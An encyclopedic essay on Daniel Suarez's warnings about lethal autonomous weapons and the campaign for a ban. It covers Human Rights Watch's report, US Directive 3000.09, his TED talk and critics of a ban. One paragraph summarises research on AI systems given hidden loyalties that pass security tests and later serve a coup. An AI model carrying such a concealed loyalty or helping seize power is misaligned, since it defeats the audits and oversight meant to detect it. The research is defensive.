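# Daniel Suarez and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

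## 2012: Suarez's first warnings and the first calls for a ban

Daniel Suarez is an American novelist and former software developer who has warned about autonomous weapons since 2012 and called for a global ban on them in 2013. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners call them "killer robots", while Suarez uses the term "lethal autonomy". His first warnings came a few months before the first large effort to get a treaty. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic demanded a ban in a joint report, and two days later the US Defense Department issued its first policy on autonomous weapons. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and states have discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014.

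### Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

The armed drones in the news in 2012, the American Predator and Reaper, were remotely piloted. A person at a distance watched the video, picked the target and decided whether to fire. Military writers call this arrangement a "human in the loop". An autonomous weapon can fire without that decision. The same machine can be either kind, depending on its settings. In *Drone warfare is coming*, an interview with Wakefield (2012) for the British magazine The Spectator, Suarez gave the example of automatic sniper stations already in place on the border between the two Koreas and on the edge of the Gaza Strip. A person reportedly still approved each shot, but the technology did not require it.

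The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, apply to any weapon, and two of their duties matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. That can be hard even for a trained soldier, because in many wars fighters wear no uniform, some civilians carry guns, and a fighter who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this. Bombing an ammunition store may be lawful at night, when the street outside is empty, but unlawful at noon, when the street is busy.

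### Suarez and *Kill Decision*

In *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (Kuhr, 2015), Suarez says he grew up in New Jersey, studied English literature at the University of Delaware and moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s, where he went into software development. He self-published his first novel, *Daemon*, in 2006, and Dutton reissued it in 2009. In the novel, an artificial intelligence loose on the internet kills people and seizes the assets of large companies. The interviewer in Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* could think of only one other seriously talented novelist who could also write code, Neal Stephenson.

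Suarez told Wakefield that he got the idea for a book about drones from watching a hobbyist's quadcopter steer around obstacles. It reminded him of a bee among flowers, and he said such a machine could slip into places normally out of bounds. The book, *Kill Decision*, came out in July 2012. Its heroine, Linda McKinney, studies African weaver ants, whose colonies kill whatever enters their territory. Unknown people steal her computer models of the ants to run swarms of autonomous drones, and attacks that nobody can trace begin inside the United States. The title is a military term for the authority to use lethal force.

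### The interview in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

Suarez explained the fears behind the novel in a September 2012 interview for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. The interviewer was Frank Rieger, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. Rieger began with Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and that some observers thought had opened the way to unrestrained cyberwar. He asked whether drones would have a similar effect, and Suarez thought they would. Suarez described drone warfare as a physical cousin of cyberwar, because both are new ways of fighting that cost little and carry little risk. States and criminal organisations had been quick to take up cyberwar. With fifty countries working on drones, he expected a sudden increase in the variety of designs, from supersonic aircraft to swarms of disposable killing machines. IALANA,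 an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms, has republished the interview in German.

Anonymity worried him most in the comparison. He used the term "anonymous war" for attacks by cheap autonomous weapons that cannot be traced to a sender. A country might capture such a drone undamaged, he argued, and still not know who sent it, because the parts would come from China, like nearly everything else, and are also used in consumer electronics. A country that cannot identify its attacker cannot retaliate, so superior firepower no longer deters attacks, and even weak opponents may come to see them as an ordinary instrument of foreign policy. A month earlier, he had told Wakefield that a good programmable quadcopter cost $500 to $800, while a suicide bomber cost $10,000 to $50,000 in payments to the family and might talk if captured. Suarez based his forecast on analogy and named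 no untraceable drone attack that had already taken place.

Suarez did not expect NATO governments to give up the human decision soon, at least officially. But he saw strong pressures to do so: drones produced more video than people could watch, an enemy could jam the radio link to a pilot, and a government could deny having sent a weapon that needed no pilot.

Rieger also asked how soon someone could program a drone to target a phone by its identity number. Suarez replied that this was probably possible already, though making it work well would be harder. He said a state that cared about human rights would hesitate to use a system that made mistakes. A criminal gang or a rogue state might not mind the mistakes, and some attackers would want to cause chaos.

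That led him to the problem of whom to prosecute. Once autonomous drones were in use, he said, the public and even commanders would struggle to tell an error from a deliberate killing. The soldiers who launched the drone might know only how to handle and service it, and might never see its camera images. A court in The Hague would not charge the drone's firmware with a war crime, so the possible defendants were the manufacturer, the buyer and the operating crew, who could each blame the others. Suarez expected governments to tolerate mistakes, especially in secret conflicts, as long as the drones did not kill their own people or large numbers of civilians.

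Suarez most feared the political effects of autonomous weapons. He asked why equal voting rights would last if powerful people in government, business or crime could use force cheaply, reliably and at no risk to themselves. He knew of no period in which democracy had survived once citizens could no longer credibly defend their rights, and he thought that nobody shares power unless they have to. He expected authoritarian governments to gain most, because they could combine the weapons with mass surveillance and keep control despite widespread resistance. He had told Wakefield, "War should require buy-in from other human beings who choose to follow." A ruler with enough robots would not need their consent. These claims are about history as much as technology, and in 2012 Suarez asserted them more than he argued for them.

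He proposed separate remedies for civilian and military drones. Civilian drones should carry a legible number and be colour-coded, for example green for municipal, blue for state and red for private. Each should also broadcast a unique identity on a standard frequency, so that anyone could look up its owner on the web and perhaps see on a map where it was and had been. An attacker would leave the transmitter off, but an unmarked drone would then stand out.

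For military drones, Suarez thought the only way to avoid the nightmare was through international treaties and cooperation, which he admitted sounded boring but had worked before. Rieger asked what would make states sign a treaty about weapons that hide their sender, since deterrence had kept the Cold War stable because each side knew whom it would strike back at. Suarez conceded that the threat of mutual destruction would not work for these weapons, but he expected leaders to sign anyway because political and business leaders would be the preferred targets. He said the treaty had to explicitly restrict the use of robotic weapons against individual citizens, and not only against heads of state. Otherwise rulers would be tempted to spare each other and keep the weapons for use against protesters, who cannot afford defences against drones. His argument gives leaders a reason to protect themselves,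 but not their opponents at home. For that, he relied on the public understanding the danger by the time the first symptoms appeared.

Suarez did not call for a ban until the next year. He told Rieger that lethal autonomous drones would appear sooner or later, so law-abiding states should have the best drones, if only to protect themselves from other drones, and the best legal rules for using them. He left the advice about owning the best drones out of his 2013 talk. He had taken a stricter position on killing people with Wakefield, saying that democracies should not let weapons kill people without a human in the loop, though they would need drones that destroy other drones on their own. He also told Rieger that readers who agreed that the world needed a legal framework should support a group called ICRAC. The Campaign later listed the Rieger interview on its website under the title *Swarming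 Killing Machines*.

### ICRAC

Four academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009. In its *Mission Statement* (2009), the committee asked governments to begin discussing arms control for military robots. It proposed that the talks consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, on the principle that machines should not make the decision to kill people, and limiting the range and weapons of remotely piloted ones. It wanted a ban on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robot weapons in space, and warned that such systems could make it easier to start a war. The committee did not move from asking for a discussion to demanding a treaty until July 2014, as Sauer reported in *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014).

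A majority of the participants at a workshop in Berlin in October 2010 endorsed a longer statement, which is close to Suarez's views on several points. The signatories feared that these weapons would draw states and non-state groups into kinds of warfare that leave citizens less safe. They also wanted restrictions on armed drones below a minimum size, which would cover the small swarming machines in his novel.

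However, ICRAC's Berlin signatories and Suarez differed over owning the best drones. The signatories urged the world to reject outright the claim that robots must be able to use force autonomously to defend themselves and prevail over opponents. If bans on autonomy made robots less effective against each other, they wrote, so much the better. They allowed exceptions where automation was long customary or necessary to protect human life from an immediate threat. Some of the defensive drones Suarez had in mind might fit those exceptions, but an open race to own the best autonomous weapons would not.

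### *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* on 19 November 2012. The 50-page study argues that governments should pre-emptively ban fully autonomous weapons because of the danger to civilians in armed conflict, according to Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*. *Losing Humanity* sorts weapons by how much control a person has. With a human "in the loop", the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it does both by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains that "fully autonomous" covers out-of-the-loop weapons and those supervised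 so little that the operator is out of the loop in practice. The term excludes automatic defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which respond to incoming rockets in a pre-programmed way.

The legal argument starts from distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians, which often requires a soldier to read intentions. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person can recognise the fear and the game, while a machine might register two armed figures and a third running towards it. Proportionality raises a similar difficulty because it depends on what a reasonable commander would judge in the circumstances. *Losing Humanity* questions whether programmers could anticipate enough circumstances to build that judgment in.

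*Losing Humanity* also argued that human emotion protects civilians in ways the law does not. Compassion can stop a soldier from killing even where killing would be legal, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, expanded on the second point in his own article. He recalled the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt, who fell or failed because their troops would not shoot. With autonomous drones, he wrote, a dictator would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". Finally, *Losing Humanity* argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, a court could not fairly and effectively punish the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or anyone else, and that punishing the machine would mean nothing to the victims.

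They recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty and national laws, and review weapons technology as it develops. They asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct. The ban would not cover autonomous robots in general.

*Losing Humanity* shares Suarez's concerns about accountability and about a dictator with an obedient army, but the dictator is a side argument in the report and close to the centre of Suarez's case. Most of the report is about what machines do badly, such as recognising a civilian or weighing a life, whereas Suarez was at least as afraid of what they would do well. He told Wakefield that precise weapons combined with surveillance could remove the organisers of an opposition before it gained popular support, with so few deaths that no international outrage followed. A machine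 that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would largely answer the objection that machines cannot tell the two apart, but it would make that danger worse. On accountability, Human Rights Watch was concerned with which person to hold responsible when a known army used the weapon. Suarez added the case in which nobody knows whose weapon it was, which makes a treaty harder to enforce.

### Directive 3000.09

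The US Defense Department issued its policy on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Its central rule, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department did not define "appropriate". It did set default limits, which depend on how the weapon works:

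| Role of the human | Term in *Losing Humanity* | Term in Directive 3000.09 | Permitted without special senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the targets | In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Lethal force |
| Can intervene and stop the attack | On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | Local defence of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but never with people as the selected targets |
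| None required after activation | Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against equipment |

The next paragraph of the directive allows exceptions to these limits. A weapon outside these categories, including one that finds and attacks people by itself, is allowed if two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that there are plans for realistic testing and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. In cases of "urgent military operational need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

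In June 2013 Suarez told a TED audience that the directive required "a human being be present in all lethal decisions" and that it had "temporarily effectively banned autonomous weapons in the U.S. military", according to Amara's transcript of *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. The first claim is wrong. The directive never used the phrase "in the loop", it allowed supervised defensive systems to fire without anyone deciding on the shot, and it let senior officials approve weapons that kill people with no human decision at the moment of attack. The second claim is closer to the truth. The department did rule out lethal force by unsupervised weapons by default, and the policy would lapse after ten years unless the department renewed it. Making the directive permanent, as Suarez wanted, would also have made the route to approval permanent.

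Many other people read the directive as he did. Defense News ran a headline saying that it kept "man in the loop". The political science blog Duck of Minerva, in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), called the headline badly chosen and noted that the department did not even require every autonomous weapon to have a human override. Mark Gubrud, a member of ICRAC, had seen the gap within a week. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), he wrote that the department's approach amounted to letting machines target machines and men target men, but that it did not rule out autonomous weapons against people. The separate guidelines for approving such weapons suggested to him that approval would not be extraordinary.

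Human Rights Watch used both readings in April 2013. Its press release, *US Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), said the directive "for now" required a human in the loop for lethal force, which is very close to what Suarez said two months later. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had been more careful in their detailed review a day earlier, calling the directive "in effect a moratorium" with the possibility of waivers and welcoming it as the first such policy by any country.

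They asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen weapons could exercise an appropriate level of human judgment, and doubted that any test could reproduce an enemy who adapts. They also objected that the directive allowed sales abroad and did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which was carrying out its own drone strikes. If other countries deployed such weapons, they expected American officials to feel compelled to follow. Suarez had described a similar pressure to Wakefield, but he thought democracies would be most likely to start using the weapons when retaliating for an attack. Human Rights Watch wanted the United States to replace the policy with a permanent prohibition and to lead other states towards a treaty. The department instead revised the directive in 2023, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found no radical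 change.

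## 2013: the TED talk and the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

### The launch in London

Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity* came out. They launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013. By then the steering committee had nine members: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Article 36 from Britain, the Association for Aid and Relief from Japan, Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi from the Netherlands. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, became the first coordinator.

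*Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, demanded a complete, pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. Some members had called for a ban earlier. Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, did so in an academic journal in April 2011. Article 36 followed in March 2012, and its *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes it as the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban. ICRAC backed the ban as a member of the Campaign, more than a year before it changed its own mission statement.

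The Campaign gave four main reasons for a ban. Two of them, the robots' lack of judgment and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, were already in *Losing Humanity*. The Campaign also feared that one country's deployment could push others into an arms race, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. It did not list Suarez's two main fears, attacks that nobody can trace and rulers who no longer need their citizens' consent. In its own press release that day, Human Rights Watch (2013) did mention that autocrats could use such weapons against their own people, which is close to Suarez's second fear.

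### The Heyns report and the first debate among states

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on an international framework. This was a weaker demand than the Campaign's, because a state can end a moratorium whenever it likes. It also left out research and development, where Heyns considered the freedom of science a powerful reason not to regulate.

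Heyns was more optimistic than the Campaign about what the machines could do. He wrote that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, and that a robot could hold its fire until someone shot at it. He thought they might comply with the laws of war in some situations, such as returning fire on a traditional battlefield. But he thought the overriding question was whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, including an enemy soldier. He argued that if the answer was no, no level of accuracy could justify the weapon.

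Several of Heyns's worries match Suarez's. He expected the public to lose interest in wars that killed no one on their own side. He warned that states could use the robots to suppress demonstrations, and repeated the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. But the two differed on evidence. Heyns pointed out that a robot can record everything it does, which could make its actions easier to examine than a soldier's, while Suarez expected investigators to learn almost nothing from the wreckage. Both could be right, because a recording helps a court only if the court knows whose robot it was and can make the owner hand over the data.

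States discussed the weapons in an international forum for the first time when Heyns presented the report on 30 May 2013. Twenty-four states took part, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban treaty, and Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Britain alone rejected the moratorium, saying existing law was sufficient. The European Union also thought the law sufficient but wanted further talks in an arms control forum. Brazil and France suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum, the treaty under which the Geneva talks began a year later. The Campaign welcomed the proposed moratorium and asked states to negotiate a ban.

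### The TED talk: weapons and political power

Suarez gave his talk about two weeks later, in June 2013, at the TEDGlobal conference in Edinburgh. The thirteen-minute talk had nearly two million views on TED's website by May 2024. According to the Amara transcript, he began with history. The best weapons of 1400 were armoured knights and castles. Only a few people could afford them, and those few held political power. Gunpowder and cannon made armour and castles obsolete, and the number of soldiers came to matter more than who they were. Armies grew, nation-states arose to organise and supply them, and rulers who depended on more of their people began to share power with them. Suarez feared that autonomous weapons, which need very few people, could concentrate power again and reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy".

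The dates fit this account poorly. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by letting states move and supply them. Cannon had been bringing down castles since the fifteenth century. In the centuries between, France, Prussia and Russia built strong monarchies with gunpowder armies, while the English parliament dates from before gunpowder mattered in war. Mass armies also did not always bring democracy, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised two of the largest in history.

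Suarez has better support for the claim that rulers sometimes trade rights for soldiers. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth defend a version of it in *Forged Through Fire* (2016), arguing that elites gave ordinary people political rights when they needed them to fight. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. But it does not follow that people lose the vote when the army no longer needs them. Onorato and his co-authors found that precision weapons made mass armies less useful in the late twentieth century. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and many European democracies later did the same without taking away anyone's vote.

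A small professional army is still made up of people who can refuse an order, though, and a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs enough of them to agree. Malinowski had made this argument with his examples of failed dictators. It does not depend on gunpowder or the size of armies, and the end of conscription does not test it, because no government has yet had an army that could do without soldiers' consent. Suarez would have had a stronger case if he had started with this argument.

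Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and then seize power without persuading anyone to join, even in an established democracy. They also describe a danger that Suarez did not raise, in which a developer builds military robots with a secret loyalty, and the robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Their remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one person controls them all. The paper is a forecast with no actual case to support it, but it shows that the political part of Suarez's warning does not depend on his account of the last five centuries.

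It is less clear how few people such a force would need. In 2012 RAND, a research organisation that works for the US Air Force, reported that keeping one patrol of remotely piloted Predators or Reapers in the air around the clock could take as many as 192 people. If software replaced the 79 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence analysts among them, the patrol would still need 113 mechanics, coordinators and other staff, who could refuse to work for a coup. Small disposable drones need far less upkeep, so the fear of an army without people applies much more to them than to large military aircraft.

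### Three pressures on the human decision

Suarez then argued that remotely piloted drones lead to autonomous ones because of the three pressures he had described to Rieger: too much video, jamming and deniability.

Suarez said that American drones had produced 71 hours of video for analysis in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so 150 people could watch 300,000 hours of video once in a year. He added that new systems called Gorgon Stare and Argus would put up to 65 independently operated cameras on each drone. If every hour of video became 65 hours, there would be 19.5 million hours to watch, which would require 9,750 people.

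In practice the Air Force needed many more people than that. RAND gives a figure of 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock patrol, because they work in shifts and some have to talk to the pilot and the troops while others watch. The 300,000 hours equal about 34 cameras running all year, which would require about 1,000 analysts at that rate. RAND applied the same ratio to all the camera views it expected by 2015 and got 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force. It called this a fictitious "scare number" and said that using the smallest permitted crews would halve it.

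Giving each analyst more screens does not work well either. RAND describes tests from the 1970s in which people looked for suspicious behaviour in staged footage of a British prison. They noticed every incident with one screen, about 84 per cent with four or nine, and 64 per cent or fewer with sixteen. RAND thought the most promising answer was software that scans the video and alerts an analyst to anything that seems worth a look, but such software was not ready in 2012.

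The numbers are therefore a good reason for the military to automate the watching but not the firing, because approving a strike takes only a tiny fraction of the time spent looking for targets. Suarez himself concluded at this point only that drones would soon select what people look at, a narrower claim than his thesis. That could still weaken human control, since a person who sees only what the software has selected has little basis for judging the selection. Heyns similarly worried that supervisors might have the power to override a machine but not the time or information to use it.

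Suarez's starting figure of 71 hours cannot be the whole output of the American fleet. American military drones flew just over 10,000 hours in 2005, according to *Nonproliferation* (2012), a report by GAO, which audits for the US Congress. Later counts of video range from 30,000 hours for 2010, given by an Air Force official in Scientific American's *The Drone Wars*, to the roughly 402,000 hours that the Air Force archives each year, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Suarez's figure for 2011 is therefore plausible, but his low starting figure produces an implausible four-thousandfold increase.

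Suarez's example of a broken link was an American RQ-170 drone that came down in Iran in 2011. He blamed GPS spoofing, the sending of false satellite-navigation signals, and expected designers to respond with drones that ignore outside radio signals and continue the mission alone. The example is imperfect because false navigation signals can also mislead a drone that has no pilot. Noel Sharkey of ICRAC had made this argument against autonomous weapons at the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, saying that an enemy could hack, jam or spoof them. A drone that loses contact with its pilot can also fly home, or go on to a fixed target that a person chose before launch. The pressure to let drones choose targets themselves is strongest when targets move or appear during the flight. Heyns agreed that broken links were an incentive for autonomy, but he put speed first because machines react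 faster than people and long-distance communication delays a pilot further. Suarez did not mention speed in the talk.

Suarez called deniability the most powerful of the three. He expected spies to steal successful designs and contract factories to copy them, so that wreckage would no longer identify the attacker. This was the anonymous war he had described to Rieger, and he thought it would tempt small nations, criminal organisations, companies and powerful individuals. Official evidence from that time only partly supported him. GAO reported that no terrorist organisation had yet carried out a successful attack with a drone, although the FBI had arrested a man in 2011 for planning to fly model aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Small drones could not carry much explosive, and larger ones were harder to fly unnoticed. GAO also expected that only established developers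 would be able to arm a drone in the near term, which would have left few suspects after a sophisticated attack. Anonymous war on the scale Suarez described depended on small drones becoming much more dangerous or advanced ones becoming much easier to copy.

He also said that seventy nations were developing remotely piloted combat drones. A year earlier he had told Wakefield that fifty were developing drones. The official counts match the older figure better:

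| What the countries had done, according to GAO in 2012 | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Acquired a drone of any kind | At least 76 |
| Were developing drones | Over 50 |
| Had fielded armed drones | "Only a limited number" |

Suarez's figure of seventy is close to the number of countries that owned any kind of drone, and most of those drones were for surveillance. He probably mistook a count of owners for a count of countries building combat drones. Drones were spreading, since GAO had found only about 41 countries with them in 2004, but far fewer countries were close to an autonomous weapon than the talk implied.

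### Personal data and the choice of targets

Suarez thought that people in technologically advanced countries would be more vulnerable to these weapons because they leave more data behind. Phone locations, messages, payments and travel records show where someone is and whom they know. He showed the audience a map of a social group, showing who was in contact with whom. Software can draw such a map automatically and pick out the people with the most connections, who tend to be organisers and opinion-makers. A company might use this to decide whom to send free samples, but a repressive government might use it to decide whom to kill, and the rest of the group would fall apart before its ideas had spread. Cheap robotic weapons would also let a government reach critics who had fled abroad.

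He had already warned Wakefield that governments could use precise weapons in this way. But most of the danger comes from the data, because a government with the same map could also send police, assassins or a remotely piloted drone. States were already using drones for targeted killing in 2013. Autonomous weapons would let a government kill more people at once, with fewer accomplices who might refuse or talk. A ban would remove that advantage, but the government would still have the map.

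### The ban and the tracking of robots

Suarez concluded that the world needed a treaty on robotic weapons, "in particular a global ban on the development and deployment of killer robots", which is very close to the Campaign's demand. He wanted it before a devastating attack made countries rush to adopt the weapons, and thought the American directive could prepare the way if the government made it permanent. Yet he told the audience that autocratic governments and criminal organisations would "undoubtedly" automate war anyway, and asked democracies not to join them. The ban would therefore protect citizens of democracies from their own governments, but they would need another defence against drones used by others.

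For that he proposed what he called an immune system. Every civilian robot and drone would carry a cryptographically signed identity code from the factory. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one, so an attacker could not simply invent an identity. Anyone could use an app to see which drones and autonomous vehicles were nearby and where they had been. City authorities would run sensors and "civic drones" to find machines without a valid code and alert people to them. In high-security areas, a civic drone might catch the intruder and drag it to a bomb disposal site.

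The signature was new. In the Rieger interview, Suarez had asked only for markings and a broadcast identity. A signature prevents forgery, but an attacker can still build a drone with no identification code, so the scheme depends on the sensors. It would be better at warning people of a slow drone over a city than at stopping a fast one. The scheme is also in tension with his warning about data, because a public history of every autonomous vehicle's movements would show where many people live, work and meet, which is the information he feared a repressive government would use. He did not say how to publish the movements without revealing that information.

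### The conversation with TED's translators

Right after the talk, Suarez answered questions from volunteers who translate TED's videos, and he expressed more doubt than he had in the talk (TED, 2013). One translator said that people could already make most drone parts with a 3D printer, so small groups would soon have drones and a convention would not be enough. Suarez told him he was right, in a way. He called a legal framework "really just the beginning" and said he hoped it would make people see that the weapons threaten democracy as well as lives. He admitted, "I can't come up with the perfect solution for it."

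Another translator asked whether democracies should concentrate on defence and make sure their systems were as good as the enemy's. Suarez replied that he had once thought democracies needed the best robotic drones, but had come to see this as "a bad way to go" because the weapons favoured the attacker so heavily that defence could not keep up. He said the best defence was not to build them. He also rejected the idea of a bloodless war between robots, because each side would try to get around the other's machines and attack its leaders and citizens. Heyns had made a similar point, that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack civilians instead.

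Suarez had changed his mind about defensive drones too. In August 2012 he told Wakefield that countries would need drones that destroy other drones on their own. Now he wanted machines to detect or snare an intruder and a person to decide whether to destroy it. On this point he asked for more human control than Human Rights Watch, which did not count automatic defences against incoming rockets as fully autonomous weapons. But he was talking about slow drones over cities and did not say whether a person should also approve each shot at a rocket arriving within seconds.

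A translator from Slovenia asked Suarez whether he was campaigning alone or had organisations helping him. He said he had talked to people at Human Rights Watch, and mentioned Article 36 and ICRAC. "I am not directly affiliated with them," he told her in the TED recording, but he strongly sympathised with their work. His other known links to the campaigners are his 2012 appeal to readers to support ICRAC and a Stop Killer Robots page that lists his interview with Rieger. The page describes his novel as about weapons so widespread that nobody can tell who is behind an attack. The Campaign had not included that fear in its own list at the launch. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 had both called for a ban before Suarez did and may have influenced him, but the reason he gave the translators was that autonomous weapons give the attacker an advantage.

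## The case against a ban and how far it answers Suarez

The main critics of a ban were engineers, lawyers and defence analysts. Most were answering *Losing Humanity* and the Campaign rather than Suarez, so they wrote far more about the laws of war than about political power.

### Ronald Arkin and robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that atrocities have continued despite some 150 years of humanitarian law. He blamed this on soldiers who want revenge, receive unclear orders, learn to despise the enemy, or are young and badly trained. He thought a robot would have none of these problems. It has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when unsure of a target, even if that meant being destroyed. It could also combine information from many sensors faster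 than a person can. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, which Arkin blamed partly on people's habit under stress of fitting new information to what they already believe.

The robots would only have to be better than soldiers, not perfect. If they were, Arkin thought, armies might have a moral duty to use them, and he pointed out that Human Rights Watch had made the same argument for precision-guided bombs in cities. But his evidence about robots was much weaker than his evidence about soldiers. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation and called the work "baby-steps".

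Arkin supported the moratorium that Heyns had proposed. He considered a ban premature and probably unenforceable, and compared it to trying to ban artillery. In 2015 he debated a ban with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM. Arkin proposed using autonomous weapons only for narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the border zone between the Koreas. The weapons would work beside soldiers, and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He said he would accept a ban if the technology could not reduce civilian casualties.

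Goose replied in Communications of the ACM that nobody had proved whether technology could solve the problems of these weapons. He thought the stakes were high enough that states should act before they were certain. He said a ban would leave basic research alone and stop only work on technology that was useful solely for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly meant for them. Arkin's research was explicitly meant for them, so a ban would probably have ended the experiments that could settle the disagreement. Arkin also suggested developing software to give human soldiers ethical advice, which a ban would not have stopped.

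### Michael Schmitt and existing law

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, answered *Losing Humanity* in February 2013 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing a weapon with its use. A rifle is lawful, even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. Apart from specific treaties, the law forbids a weapon in itself only if it causes unnecessary suffering, cannot be directed at a military target, or has effects that the attacker cannot control. An autonomous weapon need not meet any of these conditions.

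Schmitt compared autonomous weapons to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The Scuds were too inaccurate for Iraq to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. Similarly, an army could lawfully send a weapon that cannot recognise civilians against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from shipping routes. A weapon intended for cities that could not tell civilians from fighters would already be illegal. Schmitt also doubted that adding a person always helps. The Vincennes's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

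On accountability, he argued that somebody always programs the weapon and somebody sends it out. An operator who releases a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area commits a war crime, as does a commander who knows of the plan and fails to stop it. This covers reckless and deliberate killing, but not the harder case in which a careful commander uses an approved weapon and it kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw.

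Schmitt was right that *Losing Humanity* had not shown every use of an autonomous weapon to be unlawful. But states can also ban weapons that the general law allows, as many did with antipersonnel landmines. Schmitt treated this as a separate question of policy and mainly argued that a ban was premature, because no such weapon existed yet and nobody could say whether it would harm more or fewer civilians than other weapons. This argument gets weaker once armies have the weapons. Goose wanted states to act earlier because he expected autonomous weapons to spread too quickly for anyone to withdraw them.

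### Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman on enforcement

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield, "one small step at a time". A 2013 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, announced a longer essay of the same name that was mainly about a ban. The post explained that the first essay had a different focus because Human Rights Watch had not yet started its campaign.

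Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the example of a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. The first version spots an enemy weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next, the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. A later version fires by itself and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. The change is so gradual that states would struggle to agree which version to ban.

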